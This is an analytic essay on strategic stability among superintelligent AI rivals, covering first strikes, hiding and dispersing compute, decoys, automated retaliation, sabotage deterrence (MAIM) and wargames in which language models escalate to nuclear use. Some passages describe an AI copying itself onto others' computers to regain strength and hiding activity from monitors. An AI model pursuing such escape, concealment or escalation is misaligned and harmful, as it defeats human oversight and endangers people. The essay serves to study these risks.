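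The defender can still hide weapons in the ocean, which is vast and noisy, and can protect mobile launchers with decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night, or attacks on the satellites used to find them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers attacks on the weapons and on the leaders and communications that control them. It concludes that a large technological lead could make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, so even an attacker with excellent sensors would be relying on a plan that had never been fully tested.

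### Slow forces and fast discoveries

Nuclear forces take decades to build and change, while AI may need much less time to find their weaknesses. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make this argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Planners therefore have to guess what science will make possible over the whole life of a weapon.

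Generous and colleagues give examples of how wrong such guesses could have been. In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold, an AI system, achieved within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have brought until 2045.

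A paper from OpenAI on international security describes how the same thing could happen to submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of normal progress by 2040, when the first Columbia-class submarine would be only nine years old.

AI could also make it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that half a dozen experts might need a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. A million dollars would then buy around two million tries, so the agents would be the better investment even if each try were a million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea.

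That comparison holds only if testing is quick and easy. A computer can check a code-breaking method in seconds, but testing a new way of finding submarines eventually requires putting sensors in the water. Generous and colleagues count submarine detection among the problems whose solutions are easy to check, which seems optimistic, though a navy could do some of the testing on old recordings and its own boats. Their examples are all successes from fields with plenty of data or good simulations. The argument shows that a sudden breakthrough in detection is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is.

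If a breakthrough did come, the defender might not find out until the attack. Generous and colleagues doubt that changing existing weapons could protect against every weakness AI finds. They think it safer to prepare many different ways of retaliating, so that no single discovery defeats them all, but acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

Slow construction would be less of a problem for rival AIs with their own factories than it is for the US Navy. If an AI could redesign and build a submarine in three months, it would be in danger only from discoveries that its rival could exploit in less time. But the first superintelligent AIs will probably depend on power plants, chip factories and weapons that humans built, and they could not replace these quickly.

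### What would an AI have to protect?

The weights are the easiest part to save. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 13 minutes. The AI needs much more than its weights to act in the world. The table gives rough judgments for an AI that still relies on today's industry.

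| What the AI needs | How easy is it to hide? | How long would it take to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very easy | Minutes, if one copy survives |
| Chips | Easy in storage, harder in use | Months from existing factories, years if those are gone |
| Electricity | Hard for large plants, easier for small generators | Days for a generator, years for a large plant |
| Communications | Cables have known routes, and radio can reveal the sender | Hours to months |
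| Factories and robots | Hard for factories, easier for scattered robots | Months to years |
| Weapons | Easy for software, harder for missiles | Depends on the weapon |

Software is the easiest weapon to hide, but it may not stay usable. A cyberattack that an AI has prepared for retaliation stops working if the rival happens to repair the flaw it uses.

Large data centers are much easier to find than submarines. In early March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf with drones and missiles. *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain, where a drone landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and there was also water damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*,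 reports that the sites went offline, disrupting services including banking and payments.

Cloud companies commonly spread their work over several neighboring sites, so that the others can take over if one has a fire or loses power. Amazon had this kind of backup, but it did not work because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). An enemy can deliberately cause simultaneous failures that would rarely happen by accident.

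At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months and listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit the sites more than once, so an AI might also have to make repairs while still under attack.

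These attacks are good evidence that an ordinary data center is fragile, since drones put several out of action for months. They are weaker evidence that a whole network is fragile, because Amazon has data centers on other continents and Iran was not trying to destroy the company. A superintelligent attacker would have to hit nearly everything its rival had, including sites the rival had prepared for war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient as part of a plan to avoid strategic disaster. If governments follow such advice, the first superintelligent AIs may start with better-protected hardware than Amazon had in the Gulf.

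### A surviving copy and a surviving power

An AI could bury a hard drive in a desert and be nearly certain that some copy of its weights would survive any attack. But a hidden copy with no computers to run on would not deter an attacker, who could still take everything else.

A small running copy is more dangerous to the attacker. It could break into other people's computers, copy itself onto them and slowly regain its strength. Its chances depend on how much of the world the attacker controls by then and how carefully the attacker watches for unexplained use of chips and electricity. Growth alone would not restore the balance unless the victim grew faster than the attacker. Suppose two AIs were equal before the attack, and the victim kept 5% of its computing power. If its computing power then doubled every six months, the victim would be back to its old size in about 26 months, but an attacker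 that had lost nothing and grew at the same rate would still be 20 times as large.

How much of an AI survives depends on how many sites it has and how well each is protected. Suppose it divides its computing power equally among its sites, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one.

| Number of sites | Chance that at least 5% of the computing power survives | Chance that at least 30% survives |
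|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | Practically zero |

With 100 sites, luck matters much less, and the share that survives will be close to the average of 10%. That is enough for an AI that can retaliate with 5% of its computing power, but an AI that needs 30% would do better with a single site, which has a 10% chance of surviving. To keep 30% reliably, it has to make each site harder to find or destroy. If each of the 100 sites had a 50% chance of surviving, at least 30 almost certainly would. Small sites are usually harder to find than large ones, so spreading out also tends to improve each site's chance of surviving.

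Decoys also raise the average number of sites that survive. An attacker with 100 missiles that each destroy their target 90% of the time can expect to destroy 90 of 100 known sites. If the AI adds 900 decoys that look the same, the attacker can expect to destroy only nine real ones. The decoys have to be convincing, though, and an empty building that uses no electricity would not fool a rival for long.

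Shared weaknesses in hardware or software can undo these defenses. If all 100 sites depend on the same power grid, an attacker may only need to destroy the grid.

Retaliation also requires control, where an AI may have an advantage over a state. A submarine crew needs to learn whether its government still exists and what the government wants done. A copy of an AI on the submarine already has the AI's goals, so it could choose a response without waiting for orders. It would still need to know that an attack had happened and who was responsible. The longer it was cut off, the more its judgment might differ from the other copies'.

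### Where could an AI put its computers?

Computers are hard to hide mainly because they use so much power. Suppose an AI needs one gigawatt of electricity, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Nearly all of it turns into heat, and a rival's satellites can look for the warm air or water that carries the heat away. A superintelligent AI could find ways to do the same thinking with less power, but it would still give off heat from the power it used.

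The table compares the main options, again as rough judgments based on today's industry.

| Option | How easy to detect? | Cost and time to build | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site on the surface | Very easy | Lowest cost, one to several years | None |
| Deep underground | Fairly easy, because of digging, power lines and heat | High cost, several years | Little |
| Thousands of small sites | Hard, if they look like ordinary buildings | Moderate cost, months if the buildings already exist | Large for training one model, small for running many copies |
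| Submarines and other mobile sites | Hard in the deep ocean, easier on roads | Very high cost, years | Large, because of weak links to other sites |
| Orbit around Earth | Very easy | Very high cost, years | Moderate, with difficult repairs |

Rock protects well against drones and most missiles. But a buried site still needs air or water for cooling, and usually a power line from outside, so an attacker may be able to shut it down without reaching the computers. The site could store fuel instead of relying on a power line. Running a gigawatt site on diesel generators for 30 days would take roughly 200 million liters.

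Thousands of small sites could store the same fuel much less conspicuously. If the AI split its gigawatt among 10,000 sites, each would use 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes. Each site would need about 20,000 liters of fuel for a month, which fits in one tanker truck. The AI could put them in warehouses, offices and factories, where their power use would look normal.

Spreading out slows communication. A signal takes about five thousandths of a second to travel through 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber, and an advanced AI chip can do trillions of calculations in that time. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, so they sit idle when those results have to travel far. Copies of an AI that work on separate tasks need to communicate much less. An AI might therefore train new models at a few large sites that it expected to lose in a war, and keep enough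 small sites to fight without the large ones.

Preparing for a surprise attack would slow the AI's growth in peacetime. A rival that put everything in large, efficient sites could grow faster, though it would also be more exposed to a first strike. An AI that devoted too many resources to surviving a surprise attack could end up too small to resist a later one.

Undersea sites are the hardest to find, and the cold water carries away their heat. Their main problem is communication, because most radio waves barely penetrate seawater. To send a long message, a submarine has to raise an antenna or come close to the surface, where a rival may notice it. A submarine could carry weapons and a copy of the AI to control them, but it would be a poor place to do most of the AI's thinking.

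An AI could not hide in orbit. A gigawatt of computing would need about three square kilometers of solar panels and another square kilometer or more of radiators to shed heat. A rival could see the panels and radiators from the ground and predict where they would be next week. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are nonetheless shifting the balance in orbit decisively toward defense, because shooting down one satellite achieves little.

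That argument applies better to communications than to computing. An AI could spread its gigawatt of computing over 10,000 satellites, but each would need about 300 square meters of solar panels, making it a much bigger and more expensive target than a communications satellite. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could also disable many satellites at once. Orbit would still be useful as one of several locations, because a weapon that works against buried sites or submarines probably wouldn't work against satellites.

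### Does distance protect rivals in space?

Much farther from Earth, distance itself becomes a defense. Rob Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, explains an argument by Beren Millidge that a war between galaxies would strongly favor defenders. It imagines two neighboring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart. The civilization in each one uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. An attacker would have three main weapons:

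- Lasers arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If power stations across a galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to one target. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive.
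- Fast projectiles can steer toward a target that moves. But if one flies at 90% of the speed of light, it arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did.
- Invasion fleets have to slow down at the other end. Their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and they would then face an enemy that had all its industry nearby.

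A careful defender would spread out over billions of small habitats on random paths, and keep little around stars because their movements are easy to predict. It would also hide weapons so it could strike back after an attack. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use up more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that only wanted paperclips would get more of them by not attacking.

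Distance matters so much for lasers because a distant target has time to move away from its expected position. Suppose a target changes its speed by one kilometer per second just after the attacker's last view of it. The table shows how far it will be from that position when the beam arrives.

| Where the target is | Delay before the beam arrives | Distance from the expected position |
|---|---|---|
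| 1,000 km away, in Earth orbit | 0.007 seconds | 7 meters |
| Near Mars, at its farthest from Earth | 44 minutes | 2,700 km |
| Near the closest star | 8.5 years | 270 million km |
| In the neighboring galaxy | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

If the attacker doesn't know which way the target went, it has to cover an area that grows with the square of the distance the target has moved. Covering that area is hopeless between galaxies. In Earth orbit, a shot that is off by seven meters may still hit part of a large satellite. A ship near Mars could dodge a narrow beam, but a city on the planet can't move out of the way.

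Distance would therefore protect rivals in the same solar system much less, and their case is more urgent because every AI will start there. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery* expects an AI on Earth to have the advantage over one in space at first, since a cheap projectile could wreck a giant structure such as a space laser. The AI in space might later gain the advantage because it could collect far more of the sun's energy.

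Millidge's argument also assumes that the defender is prepared, that both sides' technology has reached its limits, and that no unknown physics helps the attacker. It covers only physical weapons. A message that could corrupt or persuade an AI would travel at the speed of light, and the attacker would not need to know its target's exact location, because the target would be listening. Two AIs that stopped listening to each other would be safer, but they could not negotiate or trade.

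### Who gets to launch?

If a settled galaxy is nearly impossible to conquer, the most important contest may be over who settles it. Millidge argues that an AI could win almost everything without destroying its rivals, by stopping them from launching probes. The rivals would survive on Earth while it took the rest of the reachable universe. Millidge thinks the ban would have to last thousands and perhaps millions of years, until colonies in distant galaxies were secure. One AI might be able to enforce it if it controlled most of the sun's energy. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly thinks that whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the sun has a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage, if AI has not already settled the matter.

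Preventing every launch for so long would be difficult. If one probe tried to leave each year and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, there would be a 63% chance that at least one escaped within 1,000 years. By then, the AI that controlled launches would have claimed the nearby stars, but not necessarily the distant ones.

Over intergalactic distances, a small difference in speed matters more than a short delay in launch. A probe that left a year after its rival but flew at 90.1% of the speed of light, instead of 90%, would overtake it after about 810 light-years. Most galaxies are millions of light-years away, so a short head start would decide only who got the nearest stars, and the fastest probes would reach the rest first. A ban gives the side that imposes it a much larger advantage than a head start does, because that side also gains time to develop faster probes.

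Other writers think spreading into space would make everyone less safe. *Space settlement and the time of perils* describes warnings by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres about wars between planets or even stars. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that expansion into space would bring unacceptable risks, including totalitarian governments and wars that could destroy civilization. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford takes these risks seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce them, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually leading to a federal government across planets.

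Deudney's warning and Millidge's argument are compatible for wars between planets, because planets are close together and easy to hit. They disagree about colonies around different stars. These colonies might come to want different things, and each would have to wait years to see what the others were building. Jervis's security dilemma could therefore be severe among them even if conquest were impractical, since a colony that couldn't take its neighbor's territory might still be able to destroy the neighbor's planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* grants that many settlements would be vulnerable but questions whether all of them would be. One safe settlement may be enough for a species to survive, but a rival that wants to remain a major power needs to keep many more.

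*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that strong defenses would create their own dangers, because outsiders couldn't stop the inhabitants of an unconquerable star system from doing something terrible. The inhabitants might waste enormous resources in a race to claim more territory, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. If physics allows it, they might set off a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. The chance of disaster in any one system might be tiny, but Forethought considers it inevitable that some would go wrong among so many.

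Punishment would come far too late over such distances, so Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its colony and enforce a short list of rules. It would not let any further probe leave without a copy of itself. The inhabitants could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

Nightwatchmen that all enforced the same rules would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if rival AIs ran the colonies. A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could also endanger every colony, a weakness that scattered rivals do not have. Giving the nightwatchmen different designs would avoid that but raise the chance that at least one design was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

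## Would the threat of retaliation stop superintelligent rivals from attacking?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. For this to work, the victim must still be able to do serious damage after an attack, and it must know who attacked it. The attacker must believe that the victim would retaliate, and it must have something it cares about losing. Superintelligent AIs might meet some of these conditions better than states do and others much worse.

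### How valuable must victory be?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula that shows how the threat of retaliation affects a first strike. Let *V* be what the attacker gains by disarming its rival, *p* its chance of doing so, *D* the damage it suffers from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. Leaving the rival alone counts as zero. The attacker breaks even when

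*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0

so it should attack only if victory is worth more than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

This is the comparison that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made between winning, failing and keeping the peace, rearranged to show how big the prize must be. With *I* at 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Chance of disarming the rival | Threshold if retaliation costs 100 | Threshold if retaliation costs 1,000 |
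|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 9,010 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 112 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 11 |

If an attacker cuts its risk of failure from 10% to 1%, the damage it can expect from retaliation stays the same even if failure would bring ten times as much damage. Retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent against an AI that is nearly sure of success, so deterrence depends heavily on whether the victim's forces can survive an attack.

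A successful attacker could also gain an enormous amount. Suppose an AI holds a share *s* of the world's resources and values resources in direct proportion to their amount. If it attacks, it either wins everything, gaining 1 − *s*, or loses everything it has, which is *s*. If the attack itself uses up no resources, the AI should attack whenever its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *s*. On these assumptions, the smaller an AI's share, the less the threat of total destruction deters it. An AI with half of everything would attack if its chance were better than even, and one with a tenth would attack if its chance were better than one in ten.

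Few human leaders reason this way, because most people would refuse an even bet between owning the world and dying. An AI might refuse it too, if the more resources it had, the less it valued getting more. Nobody knows whether superintelligent AIs would have values like that.

Counting peace as zero also assumes that an AI is safe if it waits. Suppose retaliation would do the AI 100 units of harm and it has an even chance of disarming its rival, so its threshold is 102. If it thinks waiting carries a 30% risk of losing 100 units of value, its threshold drops to (1 + 50 − 30) / 0.5 = 42. As Rendall and colleagues point out about states, fear of a first strike could make both sides quick to attack even if such a strike would not work.

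### Would the victim carry out its threat?

Retaliation usually doesn't help a victim that has already lost. A government can't restore its ruined cities by destroying the attacker's, so an attacker may bet that it won't retaliate. An AI has a better reason to retaliate if its surviving parts expect to recover, because weakening the attacker improves their chances. But an AI that expects to lose everything would have no more to gain from retaliating than the government does.

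A superintelligent AI might solve this problem by committing in advance to retaliate. It could change its own goals so that it valued retaliation for its own sake, or build a separate system that retaliated automatically. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar Soviet system, the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control.

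A commitment to retaliate can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. The rival would have reason to doubt an announcement, because an AI would have a strong incentive to claim it was committed even if it wasn't. The AI can't prove that it has bound itself without letting the rival inspect it, and that inspection might reveal how to disable the retaliation system.

Automatic retaliation also needs a rule for what counts as an attack. If an AI promised to respond whenever it lost 10% of its computers, a rival could destroy 9% of the remaining computers at a time. After ten such attacks, the AI would have only 39% of its original computers left, and none of the attacks would have triggered retaliation. A lower threshold would prevent this but would make it more likely that an accident, a false alarm or a trick by a third AI started a war.

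### Would the victim know who did it?

A cyberattack can be harder to trace than a missile, which usually has a visible launch site, because it may come through computers that belong to somebody else. The victim may not recognize it as an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which makes it easier for an attacker to corrupt the data or make chips fail more often without being noticed. An AI that trained a disappointing new version of itself might blame bad luck rather than sabotage.

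If only two powers in the world are capable of an attack, the victim can guess who is responsible. With five, the victim could easily retaliate against the wrong one and end up with two enemies. An AI might even frame one rival for an attack on another to start a war between them. Deterrence is most needed against an attack that finishes in an afternoon, but such an attack would leave less evidence than a slow one that only partly succeeds.

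An attacker expects less damage if it doubts that the victim could identify the attacker or would retaliate. Suppose an attacker thinks that if its attack failed, there is a 50% chance that the victim would identify the attacker, and a 50% chance that the victim would then retaliate. The expected damage falls from 100 to 25. For an attacker with a 10% chance of disarming its rival, the threshold falls from 910 to 235. For one with a 90% chance, it falls from 12 to about 4.

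### What could a superintelligent AI lose?

Nuclear deterrence works on leaders who care about their own lives, their cities and their power. An AI with backups doesn't face death in the same sense, and it may care about its data centers only as tools. Suppose an AI's computing power normally doubled every six months, and retaliation destroyed 90% of it. The AI would need about 20 months to recover, a delay that on its own would hardly matter to an AI with plans for the next million years.

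The delay would matter much more if there were other rivals. During those 20 months, an AI that had stayed out of the fight could become strong enough to destroy both sides. So retaliation might deter an AI mainly by leaving it vulnerable to third parties, and a world of three or more AIs could be safer in this respect than a world of two. This deterrent disappears if the attacker thinks it can disable all its rivals at once.

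A victim could also retaliate against whatever the attacker values for its own sake, such as a particular group of people, a region of space, or a record it wants to preserve. An AI would then have a reason to hide its goals, because a rival that knew them would know what to threaten. An AI that simply wants as many paperclips as possible has no special target, so the only real threat against it is a permanent loss of resources.

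### Does a race to build AI leave room for a second strike?

Tan contrasts the first-strike formula with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), where Tan thinks no second strike is possible. The argument concerns developers or states deciding whether to deploy an AGI before it is safe. Tan argues that if the AGI is aligned with the side that deploys it, that side dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. If it is misaligned, both sides are ruined, whether or not they took part.

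Let π be the chance that the AGI is aligned, and let *D* now stand for the cost of shared ruin instead of retaliation. When the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect:

- first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- second: −(1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same whether a side goes first or comes second, so it doesn't affect which is better. If π is 0.5, the prize *V* is 50, the disaster *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, going first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and coming second is worth −50. If *D* rises to 1,000, the values are −476 and −500, so going first is still better by 24. Each side prefers to be first if *V* is above *I*/π = 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 102 when *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

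The result depends on assuming that the rival is certain to deploy. If both sides could wait, each would get zero, which is better than −26 or −50. Tan's model covers a race already under way, and Tan contrasts it with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that covers the choice before a race begins. In that earlier choice, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first.

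The premise that the loser can't retaliate is also doubtful, because a state would still have its missiles on the day a rival deployed an AGI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed. Operators can keep launch systems disconnected from outside networks. Even swarms of tiny drones sent to jam the missile launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could survive. Delaney also argues that domination depends on the size of the gap between the two sides rather than on crossing a single threshold of superintelligence, and that a rival only a week behind would probably not be helpless.

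Even a modest chance of retaliation changes Tan's result, because retaliation harms the side that deploys first, so the harm no longer cancels out. Suppose the loser has a 20% chance of inflicting damage worth 100 on the winner before the winner becomes unbeatable. In the earlier example, the value at which each side prefers to be first rises from 2 to (1 + 20)/0.5 = 42. Tan finds that a financial penalty for only the first side to deploy has a similar effect.

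Tan's assumption seems too strong for the first months after deployment, but more plausible once the leader has had years to build new weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Tan's nuclear formula fits two existing superintelligent AIs better than the race model does, because they are deciding whether to attack each other, and a failure to align AI with human goals is not a disaster for an AI that doesn't share those goals. In that formula, to claim that no second strike exists is to claim that *p* is close to 1.

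### The attacker's dilemma

According to a 2026 argument, self-interested rivals might leave each other alone without anyone ruling over them if the world can reliably detect and punish attacks. An attacker would then have to avoid detection at every step, while defenders would need to notice the attack only once. People who work on computer security often complain of the reverse, that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

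Deterrence has a precise form in cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, studies cheaters who break the rules only if they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a cheater gains *G* if undetected and loses *P* if caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below *G*/(*G* + *P*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 90, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the loss is still 90 but the gain is 1,000, as it might be for an AI that could win control of everything, the chance of detection has to be about 92%.

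Large attacks should be easier to detect than small ones. If an intruder has a 1% chance of being detected at each of 200 sites, and the sites are independent, it has an 87% chance of being detected at least once. An AI that wants to eliminate a rival has to reach nearly all of the rival's sites, so it can't keep its attack small. The chance of detection would be lower if the sites shared blind spots.

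An attack also has to be detected while someone can still retaliate. Police can arrest a bank robber years after the robbery, but if one AI wipes out its only rival, nobody is left to punish it, however clear the evidence. The threat of retaliation is therefore a stronger deterrent when several powers could act together against an attacker, or when preparations take long enough for the victim to respond before the attack begins.

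The main reply to the attacker's dilemma is that a superintelligence would not stay where others could watch it. It could move some of its factories deep underground or into space, use them to build more factories, and attack with a weapon that nobody had thought to look for. The more of itself it hid, the less damage retaliation could do to it. On this view, the attacker's dilemma might keep the peace among roughly human-level AIs but would stop doing so soon after one became superintelligent.

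This reply is strongest for weapons that need little equipment, such as a new kind of cyberattack or an input that corrupts a rival's judgment. Factories are harder to hide, because they need energy, give off heat and require someone to build them. Rivals could also treat a refusal to allow inspections as evidence that an attack is being prepared. The other AIs would also be superintelligent, so they might think of the same weapon and know what to look for, though this is less likely if one AI is far ahead. Even if two AIs were equals, each would have to guard against every weapon the other might invent.

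### Sabotage before superintelligence exists

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for an earlier stage, when states are still trying to build superintelligence. A state that succeeded alone could dominate the others if it kept control of its AI, and might get everyone killed if it didn't, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try building superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already exists by default between the AI superpowers.

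They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model's weights, its training data or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

They think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project from it, since nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

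In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the AI that is behind attacks too late because its takeoff started later. A state with a lagging AI doesn't have that problem, however far behind it is, because it can attack with the hackers and missiles it already has.

MAIM also works differently from nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM depends on both sides being able to carry out a first strike, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to do so without suffering retaliation.

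The two approaches lead to opposite advice about data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also want states to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, because it would make spying and sabotage harder. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends hiding, spreading out and hardening the AI industry so that nobody can gain by attacking it.

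### Would anyone know when to attack?

A threat of sabotage works best if both sides know what would trigger it. A nuclear launch is a single, obvious event, but AI projects grow gradually. Delaney suggests the United States could keep adding chips and training slightly larger models without giving China a clear moment to act. Mazarr doubts that either side's intelligence about the other would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and expects both to watch each other with near paranoia.

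Delaney's review, which draws partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, gives two answers to this objection. First, a threat can work without a precise red line. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the possibility makes Russia more careful. Second, sabotage can start with small cyberattacks, which would show where the limit is and leave time to negotiate. These answers are persuasive if progress takes months or years. If an AI project could go from tolerable to unstoppable in a few weeks, there might be no time for warnings.

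The original proposal also includes inspections. AI systems could examine a data center's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, without revealing any secrets. Tan's model suggests inspections would help at first but might hurt later. The leader has time to be careful while monitoring shows that no rival is close to success. Once monitoring shows that someone is nearly finished, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system.

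Escalation is the more serious danger. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI companies may become very hard to hack, partly because their own AIs can repair their software. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed it held a secret project. MAIM also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that had never taken superintelligence seriously would not expect an attack, and might see one as an unprovoked act of war.

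Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Together, the estimates give about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it stops the United States from building superintelligence alone. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not to succeed and still expect the scheme to fail.

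Mazarr is more skeptical. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might also be able to block the attack, so the threat of one could encourage it to hurry. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one side is about to win everything. The essay therefore recommends promises not to attack each other's AI industries, better intelligence gathering, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and defenses that would let each country survive an attack and still retaliate. If progress turned out to be sudden, the promises would probably be the first part of this plan to fail.

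Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a rival's AI development. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to build very advanced AI without giant data centers, which would leave saboteurs with no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff is temporary. They want states to use it to set up inspections and develop AI more slowly.

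This debate was still unsettled in October 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite differing views on whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's project, including those of RAND analysts and David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

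MAIM could affect how many superintelligent AIs appear and how close together in time, but it would do much less to keep the peace among them afterwards. It relies on targets that are large, fragile and visible, and an AI that had spread itself across thousands of ordinary buildings would no longer have such targets.

### How language models play nuclear rivals

Researchers have tested how current AI systems respond to threats by putting language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames among invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

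Payne, at King's College London, ran a more elaborate version with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose what it would actually do. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

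| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or worse | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

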